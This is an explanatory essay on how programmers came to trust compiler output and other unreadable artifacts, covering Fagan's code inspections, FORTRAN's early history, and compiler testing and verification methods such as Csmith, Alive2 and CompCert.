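# How engineering communities came to accept artifacts no human could read

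## What did engineers get from reading an artifact?

For a long time engineers checked programs, circuits and decision rules by reading them. Since the 1950s, one community after another has put into service artifacts that nobody reads, and often that nobody could read, including machine code from compilers, generated circuits, compressed web scripts, statistical credit models and controllers fitted to data. Each community replaced reading with another check, such as testing or mathematical proof. Knowing what engineers got from reading helps us judge whether those checks were adequate.

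A single line of a program is enough to show how reading becomes difficult. Suppose a programmer wants to divide a whole number by ten, and writes:

```
number / 10
```

Godbolt (2025), in *Multiplying our way out of division*, prints the machine instructions that a modern compiler makes of a small routine containing this line. These four do the division:

```
mov   esi, 3435973837
mov   edx, edi
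imul  rdx, rsi
shr   rdx, 35
```

The first instruction puts a large constant into a register, one of the processor's small stores for numbers. The next copies the programmer's number into another register. The processor then multiplies the two and shifts the result 35 binary places to the right, which divides it by 2³⁵ and drops the fraction. The listing contains neither the number ten nor a division instruction. For the number 1234, the product is 4,239,991,714,858, and the shift leaves 123, which is 1234 divided by ten, rounded down.

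A short proof shows that this works for every number. The constant equals (2³⁵ + 2)/10, so multiplying n by it and dividing by 2³⁵ gives n/10 plus an excess of n/(5 × 2³⁵). Because n has 32 binary digits, it is below 2³², and the excess is below 1/40. The fraction in n/10 is never more than 9/10, so the excess cannot push the result up to the next whole number, and dropping the fraction always gives the right answer. Compilers use this method because multiplying is much faster than dividing.

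A reader of the instructions would need a similar argument for each constant, and some constants need extra instructions to round correctly. In a paper on dividing by seven, Mitsunari and Hoshino (2026) note that all the major compilers use the method. They also found a faster instruction sequence for 64-bit processors, which the LLVM compiler project has adopted, so the same line of source code can turn into different instructions after a compiler update.

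A programmer writes source, and a compiler turns it into object code, which consists of machine instructions. An artifact is whatever engineers put into service, such as object code, a circuit, a script, a scoring model or a controller. Inspection means that a person reads the artifact or its source to judge whether it is right. A substitute is any oversight that replaces inspection, such as testing, proof, records of an artifact's origin, or monitoring of outcomes. Few programmers inspect object code today, and the habit began to fade with the FORTRAN compiler of the 1950s.

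### Finding faults

The obvious reason to read a program is to find its defects, and this is the benefit for which we have early numbers. They come from Michael Fagan, who moved from hardware to software at IBM in 1971. In hardware, a mistake cast in silicon meant scrapping the parts. Fagan recalls in *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) that teams of engineers who read hardware designs after exhaustive testing found many defects the tests had missed. He tried the same with programs, despite considerable ridicule from colleagues, and published the results in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976).

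Fagan's inspections were formal. A good team had four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When somebody saw an error, the moderator wrote it down with its type and severity and the meeting moved on, because Fagan did not allow the team to look for solutions. The author fixed the errors afterwards and the moderator checked the fixes. If the rework touched more than five percent of the material, the team read all of the material again.

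The teams read the design first, and later the source, once it had compiled cleanly. They did not routinely read the compiler's output, although the 1976 checklist included a similar check, which was whether the expansion of a macro (a shorthand that a tool replaces with longer code) contained everything it should.

The trial at IBM covered part of a large operating system, which three programmers had designed and 13 coded. Coding productivity rose by 23 percent, even counting the hours spent on inspection, because errors take less time to fix when found early. In later testing, the inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample checked by walk-through, a looser group reading led by the code's author. People often work harder when they know somebody is studying them, so Fagan also sampled ordinary work at random after inspections had become routine, and found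 a productivity gain of 22 percent.

The best-known figure for the share of errors found by inspection comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing before the acceptance test found 8 more per thousand, and the acceptance test and first six months of use found none. Inspections therefore caught 38 of every 46 errors, or 82 percent. In one case of systems programming, where the code is harder, the share was about two thirds.

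The 82 percent figure comes from one fairly small program and counts only the errors that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out any fault that did not surface during six months of use at one insurer. Fagan, the method's inventor and chief promoter, warned that the IBM results could not represent every situation. Not every "error" was a malfunction, since the first item in the paper's sample error list is a comment in the program text that needed expanding. These figures are still the best early measure. On that evidence, careful readers of source code find most of the errors that anybody will find and leave roughly a fifth to a third for other checks.

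Most teams later replaced the meetings with a lighter practice, code review, in which one or two colleagues read each change on a screen. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 30 projects that claimed to review every change and found two that did. It classified over 1,400 changes that came out of review in those two projects. About 75 percent concerned maintainability, for example comments, names and structure, and only about 25 percent affected what the program does. The study did not weight changes by importance, so preventing a serious failure counted the same as renaming a variable. Even so, its results make it hard to take Fagan's 82 percent as a description of everyday reading.

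Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) cast further doubt on code review as a filter in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* They analyzed Google's Chrome browser and Qt, a large open-source project, and found that measures such as the number of reviewers or the length of discussion had no direct relation to the number of defects after release. Earlier defects and module size were much better predictors. But Chrome requires a review of every change, so its results compare more review with less and don't show what would happen without review.

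Reviewers do catch some real bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 8,639 review discussions from about a hundred open-source projects and used a language model to filter out remarks on matters such as style and naming. That left 865 cases, a tenth of the sample, in which a reviewer had pointed out a bug and the author had fixed it before the change was merged.

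### Maintenance, malice and responsibility

The early employee who introduced code review at Google wanted to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and to make sure that more than one person knew each piece, according to an interview in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Finding bugs was never the main reason for reading code there. All 44 engineers surveyed for the paper, each of whom had recently sent a change to review, called code review at Google valuable, and two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. Programmers in science seem to think similarly. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), about 92 percent of respondents agreed that review makes software easier to maintain.

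Engineers can get this benefit without reading the artifact itself. A maintainer who wants the program to divide by twelve changes the source and recompiles it, without needing to know what the constant 3435973837 was for. As long as the source survives and people can read it, an unreadable artifact makes maintenance only slightly harder.

There is little evidence that reading code protected engineers against malice. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists "Security / Oversight" among the benefits that the company discovered only after it had introduced review. A developer at Google typically needs the approval of at least one colleague before a change goes in, so a saboteur has to get the change past a second person. Tests are weak against sabotage because they check only the behavior that somebody thought to test, and a back door can be triggered by an input that only its author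 knows. But a reader of source code can notice only malice that is in the source. If a doctored compiler added something malicious to the object code, `number / 10` would look the same in the source.

Reading and understanding a program also gives an engineer grounds to take responsibility for it. But at IBM, Fagan saw colleagues approve requirements documents because the deadline had arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of the contents. The engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described a shared responsibility for code that worked like a social contract among peers. When the feedback came from a language model, they relied on their own professional standards instead. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that a team can hand part of the evaluation to tools, but that tools cannot bear responsibility. A substitute for reading must therefore find faults and also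 give some person or firm a good reason to answer for an artifact that nobody has read.

### Why an artifact can be unreadable

Some artifacts are too large for people to read in full. Fagan's teams read systems code at about 150 lines an hour, and he advised at most two two-hour sessions a day because people find fewer errors when they go on longer. That limits a team to about 600 lines a day. GROMACS, a molecular simulation program that Beller and colleagues studied, has about 1.45 million lines. At Fagan's pace, four people would need nearly ten years to read it once, and much of the code would have changed by the time they finished. Code review avoids this problem by having people read only what changes, but even then, according to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), their attention often flags toward the end of a long change.

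A programmer could read any line of AI-written code, but Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume. Developers are turning to AI reviewers, the best of which caught 71.9 percent of the known bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. AI review counts as a substitute for reading, because no person reads the code.

Other artifacts are unreadable even though readable source exists. Object code is the standard example. Others are minified code, which is a web script with its names shortened and its layout removed so that it downloads faster, and the parsers, circuits and cryptographic routines that tools generate from readable descriptions that people wrote. (A modern circuit is also far too large to read.) In all these cases people can still inspect the source, but they need some reason to believe that the artifact does what the source says. Engineers have found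 ingenious ways to provide one.

The hardest case is an artifact that never had a readable source, such as a statistical scoring model, medical software that learned from examples, a learned controller or a large neural network. People wrote the fitting program and chose the data, but nobody wrote the rule that the program produced. A simple credit scorecard is a borderline case, because a lender can read its table of points, although the numbers came from a calculation and not from anyone's reasoning about borrowers. Another is a controller computed by optimization, since engineers can read the statement of the problem but not a statement of the answer. Without a source to inspect, overseers have to rely mainly on the data, the artifact's behavior, and what happens to the people it affects.

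### How to tell whether a substitute held up

The test of a substitute for reading is whether it caught serious faults before they did harm, so an excellent investigation after a crash does not count. The fair comparison is with reading as engineers actually did it, which was never perfect. Fagan's teams missed a considerable share of errors in small programs under good conditions, so a substitute may miss some and still do as well as reading did. The comparison is hardest for very rare failures, which no practical amount of testing can rule out.

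Did the check survive people trying to defeat it? A check that catches honest mistakes may fail against someone who knows how it works, such as an attacker who hides code where the check does not look or a manufacturer who tunes a product to pass the test.

Did the community have to bring reading back, or add another check? This is probably the most telling of the three questions, because the answer shows what practitioners concluded when their own products were at stake. A return to reading presumably means that the substitute fell short. The absence of a return is weaker evidence, because the community may have had a good substitute or may not have looked very hard. Sometimes tools instead take over part of the reading for good. The early inspection checklists contained many items that a machine could check. Fagan later dropped the checklists and left mechanical faults to compilers and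 similar tools, so that his readers could spend their two hours on the errors that testing would find only with a lot of effort.

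## Why did programmers stop reading compiler output?

Until the mid-1950s almost every programmer wrote in machine language or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short readable name. Programmers knew the instructions in their programs because they had chosen them. IBM released the FORTRAN compiler for its 704 computer in April 1957, and within two years it was generating the instructions for much of scientific computing.

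John Backus, who led the team that built FORTRAN, is the main witness to what happened. His memory was fallible. For years he said the team had taken the idea of algebraic notation from a demonstration at MIT, until one of his own letters from 1954 showed that they were working on it before the demonstration. But the team also described the compiler in print in 1957, and several early users left their own accounts.

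### Why programmers doubted that a compiler could work

In 1954 people called any system that took over part of a programmer's work "automatic programming". Most of these systems imitated a computer that was easier to program than the real one, and they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, as Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). Programmers knew from experience how hard it was to organize a loop efficiently, and concluded that nobody could automate the job. Overselling added to their doubts. Some promoters, whom Backus (1976) called "purveyors of snake oil", credited their systems with almost human abilities to understand what the user wanted, but people who looked closer often found a clumsy program full of exceptions.

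The 704 made it harder for compiled code to compete with hand-written code. Earlier computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (the usual way to calculate with very large, very small or fractional numbers). Programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines that did this arithmetic, so a badly organized loop around them added relatively little to the running time. The 704 did the arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster, so a bad loop now took up a noticeable share of the running time. Backus's team believed that if, in its first months, FORTRAN produced code that ran only half as fast as hand-written code, "acceptance of our system would be in serious danger". So they treated the language as the easy part and put their effort into producing fast object code.

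One of Backus's main reasons for proposing the project to his boss in late 1953 was the cost of programming. At a typical computer center, the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging together therefore accounted for as much as three quarters of the total cost, and that share would grow as computers became cheaper. Most customers who heard about the plan over the next year or so were skeptical, especially of his promise that the programs would be efficient. He later admitted that the promise had rested more on faith than on knowledge.

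### How the compiler rearranged a program

Most of the difficulty lay in loops that work through tables of numbers. Suppose A is a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, and a programmer wants to add up its fifth row:

```
      DO 10 J = 1, 20
   10 TOTAL = TOTAL + A(5,J)
```

The DO statement repeats the line numbered 10 with J equal to each whole number from 1 to 20. FORTRAN stored tables column by column, so A(5,J) is at position 20 × (J − 1) + 5 in the table. The simplest translation does this multiplication on every repetition. A good hand coder would see that each entry is 20 places after the last one and would just add 20. FORTRAN's output did the same, but only where a DO statement controlled the subscript, because the team thought it impractical to track the other ways a program could change J.

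*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a compiler in six sections. The first section read the source and translated the arithmetic so that the object code calculated a repeated expression such as B/2 only once.

The compiler's second section planned the loops. It moved work out of inner loops, which run most often, and replaced nested loops with a single pass when they amounted to going through a table from start to finish. It also usually reset an inner loop's counter when leaving the loop instead of when entering it, which was more efficient. If the source code jumped out of the middle of such a loop, the compiler also had to add reset instructions along the jump's path, and these corresponded to nothing the programmer had written.

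The 704 had three index registers, which kept track of positions in a table. To simplify the planning, the compiler's second section produced code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, and the third merged this code with the rest of the program. The fourth section then simulated running the program. It chose each branch at random, weighted by any estimates the programmer had supplied, and counted how often each part ran. The fifth section used these counts to fit the program to three registers, starting with the busiest paths. When all three registers were full, it searched ahead in the program to decide which one to replace. As far as possible, it put the extra loading and saving in parts of the program that rarely ran. The last section assembled everything into binary.

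Each of these steps is easy to justify, but together they produced object code that could look nothing like the source. The code contained jumps that matched no source statement. The same DO statement could produce no instructions in one place and several groups of instructions scattered through the program in another. The first fragments of output, in 1956, often astonished Backus and his colleagues.

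Backus's written history adds that whoever wrote a section of the compiler could still explain what that section had done. *Transcript of Presentation*, the text of a talk he gave in 1978, makes this sound harder. The team sometimes thought the compiler had made an error, then studied the output carefully and realized it was correct. Many of the compiler's changes surprised even the programmers who had written the section responsible. So the output could be explained, but this could take careful study by one of a handful of people at IBM, none of whom worked for the customers. According to the IBM compiler researcher Frances Allen, whom McJones quotes in *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*, some of the code was so good that users thought it was wrong.

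### What users checked instead

The 1957 paper describes a programmer who took a one-day course, read some more of the manual, and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The results were wrong, but by studying them he found the mistake in one of his statements, without looking at the contents of memory or tracing the instructions. He rewrote the statement and recompiled, and the program was correct. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. At the pace of Fagan's inspection teams, reading his source would take about 20 minutes and reading the object code nearly seven hours. The compiler's own developers chose this example, and they conceded that one job seldom gives a good measure of a system.

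The same paper sets out how debugging should work from then on. A programmer needed only a correct FORTRAN program, so all debugging effort went into the source. Errors in the compiler, or in the machine during compilation, were handled by separate procedures. To see inside a running program, a programmer could insert PRINT statements and compare the intermediate values they printed with values worked out by hand. Anyone who still wanted to change the object code could ask for it in symbolic form, ready to alter and reassemble, although the paper warns that this option might arrive late.

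Users read the output at first. Backus and Heising write in *FORTRAN* (1964) that the computing community inspected the object programs, found them acceptable, and slowly used the system more and more. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors, recalled in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that it was "great sport" there to scan the object program and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. Users seem to have read the output to decide whether to accept the compiler, and most did not keep reading it as a routine check on each program.

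FORTRAN spread quickly. By the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, it made up 40 percent of the work on General Motors' 704. In April 1958 a survey of 26 installations found that more than half used it for most of their problems, and many for at least 80 percent of their work. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that by that autumn over half of the instructions written for some sixty installations "are thought to be produced by FORTRAN", which sounds like an estimate. He put the saving in programming and debugging costs at about four to one. General Motors, which also counted computer time, found a saving of two and a half to one over a large set of programs. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, since it came from a customer and covered more of the cost.

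IBM relied on complaints to find faults in the compiler. Hal Stern, a member of the team, received telegrams, letters and phone calls from all over the country and passed each problem to the person who had written that section of the compiler. Once that person had tracked down the error, Stern sent correction cards to every installation. One customer's complaint could therefore fix the compiler for everybody, whereas a mistake in a company's hand-written program concerned only that company.

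The compiler sometimes produced faulty object programs for reasons unrelated to its logic. In *Fortran And The Genesis Of Project Intercept*, John Van Gardner, an IBM engineer who maintained the 704 at Lockheed Aircraft in Georgia, describes programmers whose object programs didn't work properly although they could find nothing wrong with the source. When they recompiled the same source, the new object program worked. The engineers compared the two card decks by machine and found that they differed.

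To find out where the difference arose, Van Gardner recorded the sum of all the words in memory after each section of a successful compilation. He then altered the loading program to stop the machine as soon as a later compilation gave a different sum. Comparing the full memory contents revealed four words that held zeros instead of data. The compiler had apparently read from the wrong place on the magnetic drum used for storage and picked up an unused area. The drum's check did not detect the error because it compared the sum of the data with a stored total, and here both were zero. Replacing the vacuum tubes in the drum's counter fixed the fault. Similar failures were turning up around the country, and IBM began to run FORTRAN compilations on new machines before shipping them.

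Lockheed's comparison could reveal a bad object program without anyone reading its instructions, but it caught only intermittent faults. If a compiler made the same mistake every time, the two decks would have been identical and the comparison would have missed it.

### Did speed come before correctness?

The FORTRAN team had a rough standard for speed but judged correctness by feel. In April 1957 it felt that the system was "sufficiently bug-free" to send out, and it then spent until late summer tracking down the bugs that customers found. Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory received an unlabeled box of about 2,000 cards, guessed what it was, and after correcting a missing comma got 28 pages of results that were right apart from some formatting errors. Backus remarked that this was probably the laboratory's last such trouble-free run for a long time. Ryckman remembered many translation errors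 at General Motors but still called FORTRAN a major success there.

Unreliability held some users back. Norm Hardy, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalls on a web page quoted by McJones that IBM shipped a cleaner version a year or so after releasing the compiler's listings. This version left out some of the less significant optimizations, was faster and more reliable, and "finally" allowed Livermore to compile its large production code. United Aircraft had given the system a trial of sorts before its release, using part of it for real work from the summer of 1956.

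On the whole, the record suggests that FORTRAN won acceptance through speed and cost, and that most checking for correctness came afterwards. A compiler with some bugs was not obviously worse than what programmers already had. Hand-written programs were full of errors too, which is why debugging took so much machine time, and at General Motors the 704 often failed before a large program could finish. Nobody seems to have counted how many compiled programs gave slightly wrong answers that no one had reason to question. Comparing results with hand calculations could catch such errors only where someone had done those calculations.

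When an audience member asked Backus in 1978 why acceptance had come so fast, he said there were "a zillion different reasons" but "mainly it was economics", according to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*. The historian Nathan Ensmenger stresses professional status and control, arguing that automatic programming appealed to managers who found programmers scarce, expensive and difficult to manage. General Motors fits this account fairly well. It hoped FORTRAN would make its 15 to 20 full-time programmers more productive, but thought it more important that engineers could learn to write their own programs, which would relieve the programming bottleneck. Status can also explain some of the resistance to automatic programming, since programmers took pride in what Backus called a black art, and each guarded his own tricks.

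David Nofre, Mark Priestley and Gerard Alberts emphasize machine independence: people who wanted to exchange programs between different computers, they argue, came to think of a programming language as separate from any machine. Machine independence cannot be why IBM built FORTRAN, because Backus's team had no idea that languages almost identical to theirs would run on more than one IBM computer, but it helps explain why FORTRAN lasted. In 1958 SHARE, the association of 704 users, made FORTRAN its second official form for exchanging programs between members. FORTRAN III, which allowed programmers to mix 704 instructions into their source, fell out of use along with the 704. Economics seems the best explanation for the first two years, and machine independence becomes a stronger explanation after that, because a company that bought a new computer could keep its source but had no further use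 for its old object code.

### How the habit faded

Programmers kept patching object code for some time, partly because recompiling used expensive computer time. The first FORTRAN compiler took about a minute to translate a program containing only the word STOP. General Motors scheduled its 704 in 15-minute blocks and found that programs of more than 300 or 400 statements typically cost too much to compile, test and recompile. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let programmers compile parts of a program separately, so they had to recompile only the part they corrected. As compilers and computers became faster, correcting the source became cheaper than patching the object code, and there was little reason to make a patch that the next compilation would erase.

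Operating systems were slow to move from assembly language to higher-level languages. In the early 1960s the computer maker Burroughs wrote the operating system of its B5000 in a relative of ALGOL, a language for describing algorithms. The developers of Multics, a large time-sharing system, used mostly PL/I, and Bell Labs rewrote the core of Unix in C in 1973. After that, even many system programmers worked mainly from source code.

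Debugging tools removed another reason to read machine instructions. When a program crashed in the 1960s, the programmer often got a dump, a printout of memory as rows of numbers, and had to know the object code to interpret it. Source-level debuggers, which had become common on Unix by the early 1980s, let the programmer stop at a chosen line of source and look up a variable's value by name.

Optimization made debuggers unreliable. In 1982 John Hennessy, a computer scientist at Stanford, analyzed the problem in *Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code*. Suppose line 10 of a program sets `x` to 5 and nothing uses `x` until line 20. An optimizing compiler may delay the assignment until just before line 20, because this doesn't change the program's results. If the programmer stops at line 15 and asks for `x`, the debugger shows the old value, and a correct program appears to have a bug. Hennessy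 classified how optimizations cause such mismatches. He gave algorithms for detecting which variables a debugger would report wrongly, and for recovering the right value in some cases.

Many programmers simply switched optimization off while they debugged. Years earlier, Backus had repeatedly urged IBM to offer a second, fast compiler that did no optimization, though his concern was the time wasted on optimizing programs that still had errors. IBM built a single compromise compiler instead. Debugging without optimization is convenient, but the programmer then studies one version of the object code and ships another, so someone has to test the optimized version too.

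Some people kept reading assembly. Compiler writers had to, since they could hardly repair a compiler without looking at its output. Programmers who needed the most speed also continued, though they disagreed about whether it was worth the trouble. In *FTN Compiler* (1996), a newsgroup discussion of the Control Data 6600, a 1960s supercomputer, one participant said that one of its FORTRAN compilers had been much better than expert assembly programmers. Another replied that he had frequently tuned inner loops by hand and could consistently beat the compiler. Security analysts read object code because they often have no source, and an attacker who does have the source may still exploit what the compiler did with it. Developers of flight software kept checking object code because lives depended on the result, and Airbus even banned optimization.

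## What keeps compilers correct when nobody reads their output?

Programmers who stop reading object code depend on the compiler to translate their source faithfully. A miscompilation is worse than a compiler crash because the programmer gets no warning that the object code does something the source doesn't allow. When the program goes wrong, the programmer usually looks for the mistake in the source instead of the compiler.

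Compiler makers have long relied on fixed suites of test programs with known answers, although one newer method doesn't need known answers. Developers run the same suite on every version, so the bugs that survive are the ones it doesn't trigger. The manual of CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, cites a warning from 1995, when the makers of one suite found integer division faults in 12 of the 20 commercial compilers they evaluated.

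### Comparing compilers with one another

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. In a method called differential testing, a script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their output. Each version prints a single number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. If two compilers agree and a third doesn't, the third is probably wrong.

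It is difficult to write programs that have only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, such as dividing by zero or reading through a pointer that points nowhere, and places no requirement on the result. In another 52 situations, it lets the compiler choose among several options. Two correct compilers can therefore produce different results for a carelessly written program. Csmith avoids this by tracking where every pointer could point as it generates a program, discarding any fragment that fails a safety check, and wrapping arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow.

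Some of the bugs it found were surprisingly simple. This is the body of one function that went wrong:

```
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

The function should return 0, meaning false, because 1 is not greater than 255. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 made it return 1.

Over three years, the Csmith team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler, including several that engineers routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Each commercial compiler failed within a few hours of testing. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 bugs reported to them the highest priority, which blocks a release. Turning off optimization, the traditional precaution, protected only partially against miscompilation, because two of the miscompilation bugs Csmith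 found in GCC and nine of those it found in LLVM appeared even without optimization.

Csmith's random programs exercised little compiler code that the existing test suites had not, yet they exposed bugs that those suites had missed. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a compiler is correct. Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the compilers share, although Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point arithmetic or text strings, so they could not test how compilers handle either.

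### Deleting code that never runs

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to test a compiler without a second one to compare it with. The paper's tool, Orion, runs an existing program on a chosen input and records which statements are never reached. It then deletes some of those statements and compiles the program again. The deletion cannot change the program's result for that input, so if the result changes, the compiler has mistranslated one of the two versions.

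Programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I, even if they differ on other inputs. Such pairs are much easier to construct than fully equivalent programs. They still test the compiler, because it has to produce code that is correct for every possible input, and removing a few statements can lead it to apply quite different optimizations.

One example started from a program in GCC's test suite. A function compared ten values with the expected ones and would have stopped the program if any was wrong, but none was. Orion deleted five of the ten stop commands. The function was now short enough that Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, copied it into the code that called it. One optimization then handled a three-byte record as a single four-byte unit. A second treated this as an undefined read past the end of the record and left out the instructions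 that should have filled the record. The developer who fixed the bug called its cause "very, very concerning".

In eleven months the method produced 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them miscompilations. It often started from random programs generated by Csmith, but it also works on code written by people, so the bugs it finds are more likely to matter in practice.

### Checking each translation

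Random testing cannot show that a compiler translated a particular program correctly. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each translation separately. The compiler stays unchanged, and after each run a second tool tries to prove that the compiled code matches the source. If the proof fails, engineers find out before they ship the program.

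In the earlier example, the compiler turned `number / 10` into a multiplication by 3435973837 and a shift. A validator can convert the source and the output into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. Here the solver searches for a 32-bit number for which the two versions give different results. If it proves that no such number exists, the translation is correct for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. If the compiler had used 3435973836 instead, the solver could have returned 10, for which the multiplication and shift give 0 rather than 1.

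The best-known tool of this kind for LLVM is Alive2, which Nuno Lopes, John Regehr and colleagues described in 2021. It compares a function before and after an optimization, with both versions in LLVM's intermediate language, a form between source and object code. The original may allow several results, so Alive2 checks that the new version can produce only results the original allowed. Running it on LLVM's own tests exposed 47 new bugs. Compiler engineers also use it in their daily work. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii count more than 600 LLVM bug reports that link to its online version.

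Alive2 checks loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss bugs that appear only after more. It can also have bugs of its own. Regehr and Livinskii worried most that Alive2 would approve a wrong optimization. LLVM makes too few mistakes to supply enough test cases, so they generated pairs of slightly different functions, ran them to confirm that their results differed, and checked whether Alive2 reported the difference.

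Other bugs arise later, when LLVM translates the intermediate language into machine instructions. *#666, October 5th 2026*, an issue of the newsletter LLVM Weekly (Bradbury, 2026), describes a developer's proposal about an instruction called freeze, which is supposed to turn an undefined value into one arbitrary but fixed value. For four families of processors, LLVM translated freeze as an ordinary copy, so different parts of a program could read different values. The developer blamed this for "a long history of miscompiles".

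### Proving the compiler correct

Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France proved that their compiler, CompCert, translates every program correctly. Engineers have used it for some aircraft and power-plant software.

The main theorem is called semantic preservation. If the compiler produces code C from any source program S without reporting an error, then the observable behavior of C is one that S allows, or an improvement on one. Observable behavior includes the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how it stops. Improvements apply to programs that would go wrong. For example, if S divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may remove the division. The compiler may also refuse a program by reporting an error, so a useless compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem too.

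The compiler translates a program in 15 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and together these proofs give the theorem. Within a pass, the proof builds up from small pieces of code to larger ones. For example, the proof for `a + b` assumes that the compiler handles `a` and `b` correctly, then shows that it handles the addition correctly.

The theorem starts from a structured form of the program, after the compiler has read and simplified the text, and ends before the assembler and linker produce the binary file. According to the CompCert manual, about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including all the optimizations. The theorem does not cover running time or memory use, and it assumes that the formal definitions of C and of the processor are right. CompCert gives up some speed for these proofs, and its output runs about 10 percent slower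 than GCC's at GCC's first level of optimization.

Csmith exposed six miscompilation bugs in CompCert, all in the part that had no proof. Another bug made CompCert write a number too large for its place in a PowerPC instruction, because the formal definition of the processor had left out the limit. Luckily, the assembler rejected the result. After the developers fixed these problems, Yang and colleagues tested the version then under development for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilations, although they found optimization bugs in every other compiler they tested.

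John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested newer versions of CompCert on two million more random programs and again found no miscompilations. GCC, with optimization off, miscompiled one of the first million. Regehr expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in every million with their optimizers on. CompCert passed even though it optimizes.

### Can people trust a proof that nobody reads?

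Computer scientists were arguing about proofs of this kind decades before CompCert. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that published mathematical proofs often contain mistakes. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work. The three argued that a proof of a program's correctness would never go through this process, because nobody would read a long, dull proof about a program that would soon change. They also expected the specification of a real program to be about as long and complicated as the program.

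On paper, the proof that the CompCert compiler is correct would fill hundreds of pages, and according to its manual no mathematician would be willing to check it. CompCert's developers therefore had a machine check it. They wrote the proof with Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, which breaks a proof down into elementary steps. A comparatively small program within Rocq, the kernel, checks each step. Bugs in the rest of Rocq can't let a false proof through, because the kernel will reject a bad step. Experts need to examine only the kernel, the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which is far less than the whole proof. People have found serious bugs in the kernel too, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of them.

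Mathematicians had a similar argument over the four-color theorem, which states that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked far more cases than anyone could by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy. Georges Gonthier redid the whole proof in Rocq in 2005, in about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). People then had to trust only a general proof checker that many others also used, instead of a program written for this one theorem.

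The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the history of these disputes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). One of his cases is VIPER, a microprocessor that British defense researchers promoted in the 1980s as mathematically proved correct. Critics objected that the proof covered only some of the steps from the specification to the circuit. In 1991 a company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence over the claim, but the company went into liquidation before a court could rule. The dispute was about what the researchers had proved and whether that justified their advertising, so a proof checker would not have settled it.

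The objection about specifications has held up better than the one about readers. Csmith found CompCert's PowerPC fault by running programs. The fault came from a missing line in a definition, and a proof checker's kernel can't detect that a definition fails to match the real processor.

### How much do compiler bugs matter?

Random programs exposed hundreds of compiler bugs in a few years, but nobody depends on those programs. In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured how compiler bugs affect real programs. They took 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed: 27 from random testing tools, 10 from users and 8 from Alive, a forerunner of Alive2. They compiled 309 packages from Debian, a free operating system, with the compiler versions from just before and just after each fix. The packages contained more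 than 10 million lines of code.

Of the 27 bugs from random testing, 12 changed the binary of at least one package, usually affecting fewer than one function in a thousand. The researchers then ran the packages' own tests and got a single failure, in the command shell zsh. Surprised, they added SQLite, a database known for its thorough tests, and got one more failure, but the compiler had damaged the test code, not the database. The 18 bugs from users and from Alive did no more harm. Four changed a binary, and one caused a test failure, in the database leveldb. The researchers read a sample of the changed machine code and found that most changes made no difference or would matter only in very unusual circumstances.

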